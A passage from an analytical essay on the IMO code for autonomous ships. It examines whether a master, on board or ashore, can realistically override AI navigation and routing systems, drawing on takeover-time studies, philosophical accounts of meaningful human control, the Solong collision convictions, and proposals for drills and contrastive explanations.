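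Under the Code, a master could also have an independent way to take control without independent evidence that it is time to do so. The means of overriding the navigation system should be independent of that system, so a software fault should not stop the master from taking control. The chapter on fire requires independent means of detecting and confirming a fire, but the chapter on navigation doesn't require an independent way to confirm that a patch of sea is empty. Clause 10.7 lets operators check the software through "timely indicators of task status", but these come from the same software. The ship must still carry the radar that SOLAS requires, but that helps only if someone compares it with the system's picture.

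### Approving the route and objecting to the turn

A navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has verified that it is correct and approved it. This gives the master firm control of the route, so a planning system could not send the ship through rougher water to save fuel without the master's approval. But a system that revises its plan with every forecast would need approval several times a day, and a master who cannot easily check the revisions has a strong reason to approve them without checking.

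For collision avoidance, the Code requires timely action in accordance with the collision regulations, but not the master's consent, which there would often be no time to get. The system turns the ship unless somebody stops it, just as a harbour pilot's orders are carried out unless somebody intervenes. The master therefore loses the advantage of an adviser that only recommends in the decisions that leave the least time to object.

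The records may help to show whether an objection was realistic. They should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote operations and automated decisions. A master who took over could then show what the system had been about to do, which a log of departures from the recommended route would not record. But the minimum period for keeping the data, thirty days, is short. In London Arbitration 11/25, the owners obtained their weather report six months after the voyage, by which time a company that kept the data only for the minimum period would have deleted it.

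### A master ashore, and a master of several ships

Under clause 14.2.1, the master may be on board or at a remote operations centre (ROC), but must be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. Whoever takes command at a ROC should first have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

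Taken literally, the rule about persons on board would require a crewless ship that picked up survivors in mid-ocean to have a master aboard immediately. This cannot be the intent, because the chapter on search and rescue provides for survivors to communicate with a ROC. But a port technician or pilot who boards an empty ship is also a person on board, and a company might reasonably ask whether it must send a master too.

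The Code does not settle whether one person may be master of several ships at once. The rule of one master at a time limits how many masters a ship has, not how many ships a master has. Two ships with people aboard cannot share a master, who would have to be in both places. For empty ships there is no such obstacle, and several clauses assume that one ROC will operate more than one of them:

- Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing, and every flag state involved must approve a joint plan for the centre's watches (5.9.4).
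- If a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, it may be necessary to review the assumptions behind the approval (6.4.2).
- Screens showing alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass some of them to another workstation (13.4.2).
- In an emergency, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control until it is over (13.4.3).

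The last of these is the strongest argument against a shared master, since a person dealing with one ship's emergency can hardly be dedicated to another's. But a flag state could accept a plan under which a second master takes over the other ships when an emergency begins. The committee also decided that, for now, the Code did not need separate provisions on how masters may delegate their duties, so flag states will have to decide how much a master of five ships may leave to others.

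The risk grows with the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day, and these periods are independent. When one of five ships needs the master, there is an 8% chance that at least one of the others does too. With ten ships the chance is 17%. A storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update could affect the whole fleet, making an overlap much more likely. The drafters evidently considered this, since under clause 13.4.4 an abnormal situation affecting more than one ship should count as an alarm.

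A career ashore may also change what masters know. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the international training convention requires of seafarers. But a flag state may count experience in a ROC as equivalent to time at sea when it renews a certificate. A remote master could therefore keep a certificate for many years without feeling how a loaded ship moves in a heavy swell. Such knowledge was part of what masters contributed in earlier disputes with advisers.

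### How quickly a master can take over

Under clause 8.7.2, onboard crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". How realistic this is depends on how long people take to understand what is happening.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, uses conventional ships to study how long a human needs to take control. To a captain in the cabin, a ship runs itself until the officer on watch calls for help. In an online survey, 47 master mariners estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

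A person already in the control room does not have to walk there, and studies cited by Wróbel and colleagues suggest that such a person needs about 20 seconds or more. The table shows how far a ship travels in these times at 18 knots, which is fast for a cargo ship but normal for many container ships.

| Time to take over | Distance the ship covers | Distance closed with a ship coming head-on at the same speed |
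|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.1 nautical miles | 0.2 nautical miles |
| 2.9 minutes | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 6.1 minutes | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 6.0 |

These delays are not necessarily dangerous. In the most stressful calls they remembered, the captains needed an average of 3.1 minutes and had an average of 8.1 minutes to prevent harm. But a captain who needed 10 minutes would have been too late for a call that allowed 8, and the averages do not show how often captains needed more time than they had.

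The captains were recalling events and were not timed, and 47 volunteers are a small sample of the world's masters. They also had help that an autonomous ship may not provide, from an officer who looked after the ship while they climbed the stairs and could tell them what was wrong. Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. If software calls a master to an empty bridge, or to a ship 3,000 miles away, the master has to rely on alarms, at least at first.

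A company could try to comply with clause 8.7.2 by having someone watch the system constantly. This would remove much of the reason for automating, and people are bad at constant monitoring. Wróbel and colleagues describe how an operator's mind wanders when a task needs no regular action, so that situational awareness fades before anyone calls on them. Under the Code, companies should design watchkeeping duties to keep operators attentive, but the Code does not specify how.

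A better way would be to build a ship that stays safe until the human is ready. The Code already requires a predefined "fallback state" for a ship that can no longer stay within its operating limits. In open water, this might mean slowing down and keeping clear of other ships until the master has taken control. But in a narrow channel with a strong current, stopping might be the most dangerous option. A fallback state also begins only when the system or a person has recognised a problem.

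Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between letting ships operate without human intervention and requiring human oversight. Working from a draft of the code, she doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under such rules. But a system can act without intervention while someone remains able to intervene, as with an ordinary autopilot. In practice, it is difficult for the same person to be free of a task and always ready to take it over.

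### The charge of a capability gap

Neves da Luz calls this difficulty a "capability gap", which exists when a person is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to carry out that responsibility. He distinguishes it from the more familiar "responsibility gap", in which nobody is clearly responsible for what a machine does. The MASS Code makes clear who is responsible for operating the ship, but that person might not be able to do the job. He thinks the Code begins to define the conditions for real command, but he is concerned about whether they will exist in practice.

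He reads four requirements into the Code. The master needs intelligible information, enough time to use it, and clear lines of authority between the ship, the ROC and the company. Investigators need records that let them determine whether the master could realistically have intervened. He does not think an explanation has to retrace every step of a neural network's calculation, as long as the master can judge whether the output is reliable in the present conditions. That standard is sensible, but the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions alongside their own X-rays showed how demanding it is.

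UNCLOS requires states to make masters help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can order a ship towards a lifeboat, but also has to get cold and exhausted people out of the water with no crew aboard. Under the Code, ships should have rescue equipment that works safely without a crew and somewhere to accommodate survivors. If the equipment fails in a swell, the master may have a clear legal duty to help but no way to do so.

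One objection is that masters have always been responsible for things they could not control at the time. They sleep, and the master of the Ever Forward was at dinner when the ship missed its turn. The law accepts this because a qualified officer is on watch and can call the master. An autonomous ship's arrangement could be as good if its software detected trouble as reliably as an officer and explained it equally well. The software might do better than a tired officer. So the gap is not inevitable, but a company should have to show that it has closed it.

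The main defence of the Code's vague wording is that the Code is "goal-based", meaning that it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the engineering open. Liam Talbot makes this case in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, on behalf of IMarEST, a professional body of marine engineers and scientists. He points out that autonomous vessels range from small survey boats to large remotely operated ships, and that the technology changes too quickly for rules about particular designs. He asks how a ship would detect that it was approaching its limits and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe, and thinks industry, regulators and engineers should answer such questions.

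He is right that a single number would be a poor rule. A takeover time of three minutes might be more than enough in mid-Pacific and too short off Rotterdam. But the defence fits the override better than it fits "ample time" and "sufficient information". The committee describes only Part III of the Code, which contains the override, as goal-based. It calls Parts I and II prescriptive, and the two phrases are in Part II even though they require little specific.

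The Code could have required a method without fixing a number. A company could measure how long its masters take to notice and correct an error, and design the ship's warnings around the slowest results. The approval process comes fairly close, since it includes an assessment of the operators' workload and a test of the system with remote operators in real situations. However, the list of what the test plan should cover includes faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states but not takeover times, although a flag state can still ask for them.

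Not every flag state will be equipped to do so. At the May session, delegates noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships effectively. Owners can choose where to register a ship, so a state that accepts a vague answer may attract business from stricter states. Talbot also sees a danger that each operator, supplier and regulator will interpret the Code in its own way, and wants the profession to develop a common interpretation. That would help, though companies that sell these systems would presumably strongly influence it.

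### An empty bridge on an ore carrier

The first commercial use of the Code may be on ships that still have a crew. Kei (2026) reports in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. He is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which checks ships against technical standards. ABS is taking part in a study of an arrangement in which people would stay on the ship but could leave the bridge.

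The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the study, which began in June 2026. The shipowner Polaris Shipping is working with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai, its navigation subsidiary Avikus, and ABS on a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a very large ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes. The bridge would be empty only on open-ocean passages with little traffic. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to decide when the bridge can be unmanned, taking into account how quickly the crew can respond. ABS will assess whether the concept is safe and meets the rules. This is a design study, and the companies have not reported a voyage with an empty bridge.

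Including crew response times is a good sign, because it treats the human as part of the system. A rough calculation shows how much they matter. If the master needs time *T* to take over and the ship then needs time *M* to turn clear, the system must raise the alarm at a distance of at least

*V*(*T* + *M*) + *d*

where *V* is the speed at which the ship and the other vessel are closing, and *d* is a safety margin. Suppose the ore carrier makes 14 knots and needs 10 minutes to turn clear, with a margin of one nautical mile. For a drifting fishing boat, the alarm must sound at 4.0 miles if the master takes 3 minutes, and at 5.7 miles if the master takes 10. For a ship approaching head-on at 14 knots, the distances are 7.1 and 10.3 miles.

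A large ship that broadcasts its position should be easy to detect that far away, but a small wooden boat with no transmitter, in a swell at night, may not be. Detecting the boat late does no harm if the system can still avoid it alone. But if the system never detects it, no alarm sounds and the master's response time is irrelevant. On a manned bridge, an officer might at least see a light. The collision regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing", and ABS and the flag state will have to decide whether cameras and microphones can provide one.

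There is also a case for an empty bridge. An officer who spends most nights watching an empty ocean may be a poor lookout after the third hour. If the system takes those hours, the officer could be rested for the approach to port, where the traffic is. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many small boats officers now see that the system would miss. Polaris could start counting those boats while officers are still on the bridge.

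### What happens before the Code becomes binding

The IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies use the voluntary Code and report what they learn. It aims to start work on a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group kept the timetable but accepted that it was ambitious and that the IMO may have to revisit the 2030 target.

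The group ran out of time in May to draft a framework for the experience-building phase. It left that task to the committee's December 2026 session, which is also due to design a reporting form and a database and decide what to ask of the IMO's specialist sub-committees. Some experience already exists. Japan told the May session about trials using four ships and two ROCs, and Russia reported on autonomous ships under its own flag.

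Much will depend on what the form covers. Neves da Luz wants the phase to test transfers of command between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than voyages that end safely. Even after 300 voyages without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as one in 100, at the 95% confidence level. And if no master had to take over on any of those voyages, they would provide no evidence about whether a master could do so.

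Companies may be reluctant to report the most useful cases, such as failed overrides, because they are embarrassing and a regulator might use them to tighten the conditions for the next ship. Delegations in May also asked for a phase that was not "overly burdensome", which is reasonable, especially for countries with small maritime administrations. But the easiest form to complete would count voyages and casualties, and it would record a voyage as safe even if the master took over too late and was lucky.

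## What real authority requires and how to test for it

To find out whether a master could take control when it mattered, an inspector needs a list of what a master must have and a way to check each item. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have worked on such lists for over a decade, mostly for weapons and automated decisions about people. They agree that putting a human beside the machine is not enough, but disagree about what else is necessary. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of medical literature, found no consistent account of the essential conditions.

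### Tracking and tracing

Tracking and tracing, two conditions that came up often in that review, are from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he recognises.

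Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to a person and a machine working together. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it, so that if either were different, the system would behave differently. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An AI adviser that had learned to treat every faint echo in a rough sea as a wave would have the same fault, but its record would look excellent until one of those echoes came from a small boat.

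Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. These two kinds of understanding can be split between people. The programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the commander will make the important decisions, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

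This account is weak for a ship's master because it does not specify whose reasons the system must track. If a route-planning system applies the charterer's preference for saving fuel, and a manager ashore understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, the ship could be under meaningful human control even though its master has very little control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this flexibility because they want to cover systems with no operator on the spot. They also accept that a system under human control can serve bad ends.

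They do give users one important duty, which is to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. A user who skips the check and later finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible because they skipped it. That seems fair to a company that spends months choosing equipment, but it is harder on a master who joins the ship a few hours before sailing and has to use whatever is already on the bridge.

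### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the person. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that someone can do this if and only if they have four things:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of it.
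- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. A person may lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

On this account, moral responsibility requires the first three conditions together, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and also intends to reduce it. A master who could not have known about a danger was therefore not morally responsible for avoiding it, even if the law held the master responsible.

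Both accounts grew out of the philosophy of responsibility, require understanding as well as the ability to intervene, and treat control as a matter of degree. Neither specifies how much control is enough for a given job, a question Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave open.

It is hard to say which of the four conditions a ship's master under commercial pressure fails to meet. A master may see the danger, be able to turn the ship and want to do so, but expect to lose the next contract as a result. This master seems to have power, knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues would probably say that the master has conflicting interests and so lacks fitting intentions. They similarly suggest that people who must file a report after each override may not override if they expect to have no good explanation.

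That description is accurate, but it treats the master's fear as a fault in the master, when the company created the fear and could remove it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, and expresses the hope that more satisfying work will improve their intentions. But more satisfying work will not reassure a master who has seen a colleague dropped for arriving late.

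### Six conditions and their tests

The following list combines the useful parts of both accounts with conditions that have proved important in shipping. A company can provide each one, and an outsider can check that it has.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The master can compare the adviser only with itself, as on the Royal Majesty | Give the adviser a false position in a simulator and see whether anything else on the bridge contradicts it |
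| Competence to judge the evidence | The master has two conflicting reports and believes the wrong one, as on El Faro | Plant errors and compare how often the master overrides wrong and right advice |
| Time | The master finds the answer after the last chance to use it | Compare the slowest responses with the time the ship allows |
| A working means to override | The master decides to turn and the ship carries on | Take control without notice in the middle of a manoeuvre |
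| Protection from penalty | The master knows the advice is wrong and follows it anyway | Find out what happened to the last people who refused |
| A record of what was known | Nobody can tell a good refusal from a whim, or learn from either | Ask an outsider to reconstruct a past decision from the record alone |

Evidence, competence and time could all be classed as epistemic access, but they need different remedies. A master without independent evidence needs another sensor, one who cannot interpret the evidence needs training, and one who gets it too late needs an earlier alarm. A company that treats all three as a training problem will train masters who need a second receiver instead.

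The list leaves out attention and good intentions because an inspector cannot observe them directly, but they still affect the results. An exhausted officer will probably miss more planted errors, though the company will see this only if it runs some of the tests at the end of a night watch.

The test for competence has to measure both how often a person overrides wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. Suppose two masters each receive 1,000 recommendations in a simulator, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 100. The first rejects 80 of the wrong recommendations (80%) and 20 of the right ones (about 2%). The second rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, or 10% of each. A count of overrides would rate them equally, but the second master could have done as well by choosing 100 recommendations at random. The workers at the child-abuse hotline passed a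 version of this test, because they followed the risk score less often when it was wrong.

The pass mark depends on the adviser and on how much harm an error does. In the earlier example, where the adviser's accuracy had fallen to 70%, overruling it was worthwhile only if the master caught at least 23% of the dangers it missed. A master who catches 18 of 20 planted errors is far above that mark. But with only 20 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the result would not justify ranking this master above a colleague who caught 16. Results from a whole fleet would be much better evidence about the equipment and the training than about any one person.

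Checking what happened to people who refused takes little work, but the results are easy to misread. If no master in the fleet has ever refused the adviser's route, the adviser may be very good or the masters may be afraid. If ten have refused, the company can compare what happened to them with what happened to everyone else. Suppose nine in ten masters are normally offered another contract, but only five of the ten who refused were. If refusing made no difference, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about once in 600 times. The company might have had other reasons for letting some of them go, but it would have to explain the difference, and masters would have noticed the pattern long before an auditor did.

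Testing the override on a real ship carries some risk, so it should be done in open water with no other vessels nearby. The test should include difficult cases, such as taking over while the system is halfway through a turn. Testing the record requires only a past voyage and someone who was not aboard. From the record, that person should be able to establish what the screen showed, what other evidence the master had and when, and why the master decided as they did. An entry reading "Heavy weather, safety of crew" would fail this test.

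### Punishment as a substitute

A state could skip most of this and hold the master liable. A person who may go to prison has a strong reason to look out of the window, and a negligence law applies to any equipment, even if it was invented after the law was passed. Regulators do not have to decide how long "ample time" is, and the master, who knows the ship, can decide how much checking each situation needs. Sterz and colleagues likewise expect people who must answer for their conduct to try harder to stay informed.

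In the model of Athey and colleagues described earlier, a penalty raised effort noticeably when the adviser was poor but hardly at all when it was excellent. Liability can also push a master towards accepting bad advice. Suppose that following a recommendation carries a 2% chance of an accident and rejecting it a 1% chance. If prosecutors charge 5% of masters who have an accident while following approved advice, but 30% of those who have one after rejecting it, the chance of prosecution is 0.1% for following the advice and 0.3% for rejecting it. A master worried mainly about prosecution would follow the advice, even though doing so doubles the chance of an accident. These figures are invented, but a master who followed the approved system would plausibly find an accident easier to explain.

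The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that blame may fall on a person who had little control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The company then has less reason to fix the technology or its own practices.

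Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the same concern to researchers who sign off on AI work. They consider approval substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override or escalate. Otherwise, approval may become a formality that leaves the person to take the blame for something they could not control.

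Blame may not produce the sense of responsibility that is supposed to keep people alert. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns how people felt about the crash rather than how carefully they had watched beforehand. Still, threatening people with blame for outcomes they feel unconnected with seems unlikely to be the best way to make them watch.

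### The conviction of the master of the Solong

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber in eastern England with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The explosion and fire killed Mark Pernia, an able seaman who was greasing equipment at Solong's bow. Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. He had not called Pernia to the bridge as a lookout, and he did not turn, slow down or sound an alarm. In February 2026 a jury in London convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter.

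Prosecutors had to prove that Motin owed Pernia a duty of care and broke it, that the risk of death was serious and obvious, that the breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it, and that the negligence was exceptionally bad. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026), the tanker was visible on the ship's systems for more than 30 minutes and to the naked eye for 12. At 16 knots, Solong would cover just over three nautical miles in 12 minutes. Experts found no fault in the navigation equipment, and the prosecution rejected Motin's claim that the rudder had failed.

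In *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026), the judge, Andrew Baker, assessed Motin's culpability by deciding whether he had failed to notice the tanker or had seen it, failed to steer clear and warned nobody. Baker preferred the first explanation, "a gross failure to identify the collision risk", and sentenced Motin to six years. He also found that Motin had knowingly broken SOLAS by routinely sailing without the bridge watch alarm, which is meant to sound when the person on watch stops responding. Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" but made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

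Motin was not a moral crumple zone. He had a working radar, a window, a lookout on call, 40 years at sea and more than half an hour. He could steer the ship, and nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that anyone would have penalised him for going around a tanker. The ship's recorder preserved enough evidence to contradict his story. He met every condition on the list but did not pay attention, which the law can fairly require a master to do. The court expected him to keep a lookout, use the equipment he had and leave the safety devices on, not to outperform a machine.

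The case is less useful for predicting what would happen to a master whose AI adviser had left a vessel off the display. If the vessel was a tanker in clear weather, the master would probably fare no better than Motin, because the risk would have been obvious to anyone who looked. If it was a wooden boat in fog that no other instrument on the bridge could detect, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the risk was obvious. Because manslaughter requires an obvious risk, masters have some protection against Elish's problem. Lesser offences have lower standards of fault and may give them less protection.

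The threat of prison did not keep Motin attentive either. He had captained the Solong for 15 years under the same law, and the judge described him as complacent. One case cannot show that the threat fails in general, since masters who stay alert because of it don't end up in court. But a good adviser produces long periods without accidents, and after years without one, a master may not believe that the threat applies to him.

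The civil case fits Elish's argument better. Maritime law lets a shipowner cap the total paid for an accident. The tanker's owners tried to have the cap removed, which required showing that the loss resulted from the Solong's owners' own act, done intentionally or "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (2026), Baker upheld the cap. The master's conduct does not count, however bad it was. Knowledge held by the designated person ashore is not automatically the owner's knowledge, because that is not a decision-making post. There was no basis for alleging that a director had known about dangerous practices on board and done nothing.

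The owners still have to pay up to the cap, which exists partly so that insurers can cover the risk. But the company's loss is limited, while the person on the bridge goes to prison. Lawyers in the case could find only one earlier English decision that removed the cap under the present rules, and it involved an owner whose controller had asked the crew to sink the ship.

Baker allowed that an owner who knowingly kept a dangerous master in command could lose the cap, if the decision was reckless and the owner realised that a loss of that kind would probably follow. A company that receives constant data from its ships' bridges may find it harder to say that it did not know. The managers could respond by fixing the problems the data show, or by making sure that no report of them reaches a director.

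A human adviser can share the blame with the person in command. On 28 July 2026 the cargo ship Misje Verde ran down a small motorboat north of Gothenburg, killing two people. *Pilot and master both convicted*, a summary of the district court's judgment, reports that the court found both men guilty of causing death through negligence. By taking over the steering and navigation, the pilot had also taken on the duty to keep a lookout, so his liability followed from his real authority over the ship. If an AI system had been steering in his place, the master would have stood trial alone, unless prosecutors could bring a case against whoever built or installed it.

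### Judging first

If liability cannot supply the missing conditions, training and design may supply some. Sterz and colleagues explain that a recommendation can act as an anchor, making people notice the facts that agree with it. They describe two remedies, forcing people to think about a case for a while before the final decision or withholding the AI's output until they have reached their own view. Making people think first partly counters the anchor, though they also like the system less. Sterz and colleagues do not quantify the benefit.

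Judging first also lets a company measure the adviser's influence. An officer might write down "pass astern of the ferry" and then see the adviser recommend passing ahead. Over many such decisions, the company can count how often the officer changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often a wrong answer to a right one. The Antwerp survey asked for answers both before and after the advice, but its assistant was always right, so the survey could measure only changes from wrong answers to right ones.

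A master who judges before seeing the adviser's recommendation still lacks independent evidence if both use the same radar. Judging first also takes time, which hardly matters for a route with a day to spare but could be dangerous in a close encounter. A sensible compromise might be to hide the recommendation in one out of ten quiet encounters, which would keep officers in practice and provide regular measurements. The alarm for immediate danger would stay on throughout.

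### Drills with false alerts

Drills also have a good rationale but few numbers to support them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. Tsipursky, in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes an exercise for ships' officers. The AI presents a reassuring summary of a developing situation, and the instructor supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which to believe. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state the summary's claims, identify the observations that would confirm or contradict them, name what is still unknown, and explain when to call the master.

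Those questions might have led the second officer of the Royal Majesty to check the other receiver or report the missing buoy. But Tsipursky reports no trial, so it is unclear how much the exercise would improve performance or how soon the effect would wear off.

A drill that hides a real ship from the display, but leaves it on the raw radar or visible from the window, is more useful than one that adds a false alert. It teaches officers that they can check the display even when it shows no danger. A false alert, which warns of a ship that is not there, tests whether an officer can dismiss a warning. Too much practice at this could be harmful, because officers should usually heed a good adviser's warning even when they see no danger themselves.

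Errors are also much more common in a drill than at sea. Officers who expect five planted errors in an afternoon will look for them. The same officers may be far more likely to miss an unannounced error after six uneventful months, so a company should trust the results of unannounced tests more. It can run these tests safely by replaying recorded traffic in a simulator and telling officers that the session is about something else.

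### Explanations

Explanations have been researched more, but the research has mostly measured the wrong thing. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships, selected from four databases. In these studies, explanations improved people's understanding more consistently than their trust. Much of the advice to designers was based on subjective experience and had not been tested.

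An explanation should help the master accept right advice and reject wrong advice, rather than simply raise trust. A master who understands an adviser better may find good reasons to trust it less, and the explanation would then have worked. Zheng and colleagues observe that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together, which agrees with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

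Extra evidence can help an operator more than an explanation can. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator study in which an operator handled an encounter using radar plots alone, then again with a camera added. With the camera, the operator slowed down before making a sharp turn, which was more cautious and safer. This is one operator's behaviour, but unlike an explanation drawn from the radar, a camera can reveal something the radar missed.

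A contrastive explanation tells a navigator why a system recommends one manoeuvre rather than another, instead of listing everything that went into the recommendation. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this promising approach with a collision-avoidance system. The system gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty on several factors, such as collision risk, compliance with the collision regulations and distance from the planned course, and recommends the one with the lowest total. The explanation names the factor on which the alternative's penalty exceeds the recommended manoeuvre's by the most.

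Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters, and together they accepted 12 of the system's 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, where the officers wanted to radio the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The officers found the system's explanations useful for understanding it, especially in complicated traffic, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The explanations also seemed to add to their workload. One officer largely ignored them in the simplest encounter because the track on the screen was clear enough.

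Four people are too few to show that the method works, and Jose and colleagues call the study exploratory. They also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations for their novelty. The trial did not measure performance, the officers could pause and rewind the video, and the system had the exact position of every other ship. The trial therefore offers no evidence on whether a contrastive explanation helps a master notice a bad recommendation.

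The formula uses only the factors on which the recommended option is better, so the explanation leaves out what the navigator would give up by accepting it. A designer could easily add a second sentence naming the factor on which the recommendation does worst, which might well be more valuable to a master than the first.

### A storm route under charterer's orders

Suppose a loaded bulk carrier is about to leave Norfolk, Virginia, for Rotterdam in January. An AI planner recommends a northern route along the edge of a storm. A southern route would take 18 hours longer and cost $30,000 more in hire and fuel. The charterer orders the northern route. The master knows that one of the hatch covers leaked on the last voyage and that the crew has made only a temporary repair. Neither fact is in the planner's data.

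The planner estimates a 0.4% chance of serious water damage on the northern route and 0.1% on the southern one. If the damage would cost $3 million, the southern route saves $9,000 on average, much less than it costs. The planner's recommendation is sound for a ship with good hatches. The master thinks the weak hatch makes damage five times as likely on either route, or 2% and 0.5%. The southern route then saves $45,000 on average, and the master should take it, even before counting any risk to the crew.

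The master asks the planner why it did not choose the southern route. Suppose the planner scores routes so that lower is better. The northern route scores 30 for time and fuel and 20 for weather, a total of 50, while the southern route scores 60 and 5, a total of 65. A contrastive explanation of the kind Jose and colleagues tested would include the time and fuel saved by going north. It would omit what the master needs to know, that the northern route scores 15 points worse on weather.

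The table scores the master's position on each condition, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly met and 2 for met.

| Condition | The master's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Has inspected the hatch; the public forecast probably uses much of the same weather data as the planner | 1 |
| Competence | Fifteen years in command, but has never faced planted errors in this planner | 1 |
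| Time | A day and a half before the two routes separate | 2 |
| Means to override | The planner has no connection to the steering | 2 |
| Protection from penalty | The manual promises support, but the last master to take a longer route was not offered another contract | 0 |
| Record | The planner logs the extra fuel but does not save the forecast the master saw | 1 |

Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which overstates the master's authority because a high score on one condition cannot make up for a zero on another. Having plenty of time does not help a master who is afraid to use the answer. With these scores, the master will probably work out correctly that the ship should go south but still take it north.

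The master could improve several of the scores before the routes separate. He or she can photograph the repair, ask a surveyor to inspect it before sailing, save both forecasts, and write down the reason for going south before any bad weather arrives. That would be a much better record than the owners had in London Arbitration 11/25, and the leaking hatch is the kind of specific reason that was missing in The Hill Harmony. The record could also help protect the master, since the company could show it to the charterer.

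It would not settle the next contract. Only the company can do that, and the master can ask for its support in writing while the ship is still in port. If the hatch is weak, the company may lose the dispute over the $30,000 anyway, because an owner normally has to provide a ship that is fit for the voyage. A manager who understands this has a reason to blame the master for the cost, but a better reason to pay for a proper repair before the ship sails.

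## Other laws that promise a human final decision

The master bound for Rotterdam could go on deck and look at the hatch cover. Other laws also promise that a human will make the final decision, but many of the people they put in charge have nothing similar to inspect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers officials, employers and others who use AI to make decisions about people's lives. A handful of national and international commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both cases, the wording is much firmer on who decides than on what that person will know.

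### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or helps decide asylum cases. Marine equipment has its own EU approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply directly to an AI adviser on a ship's bridge.

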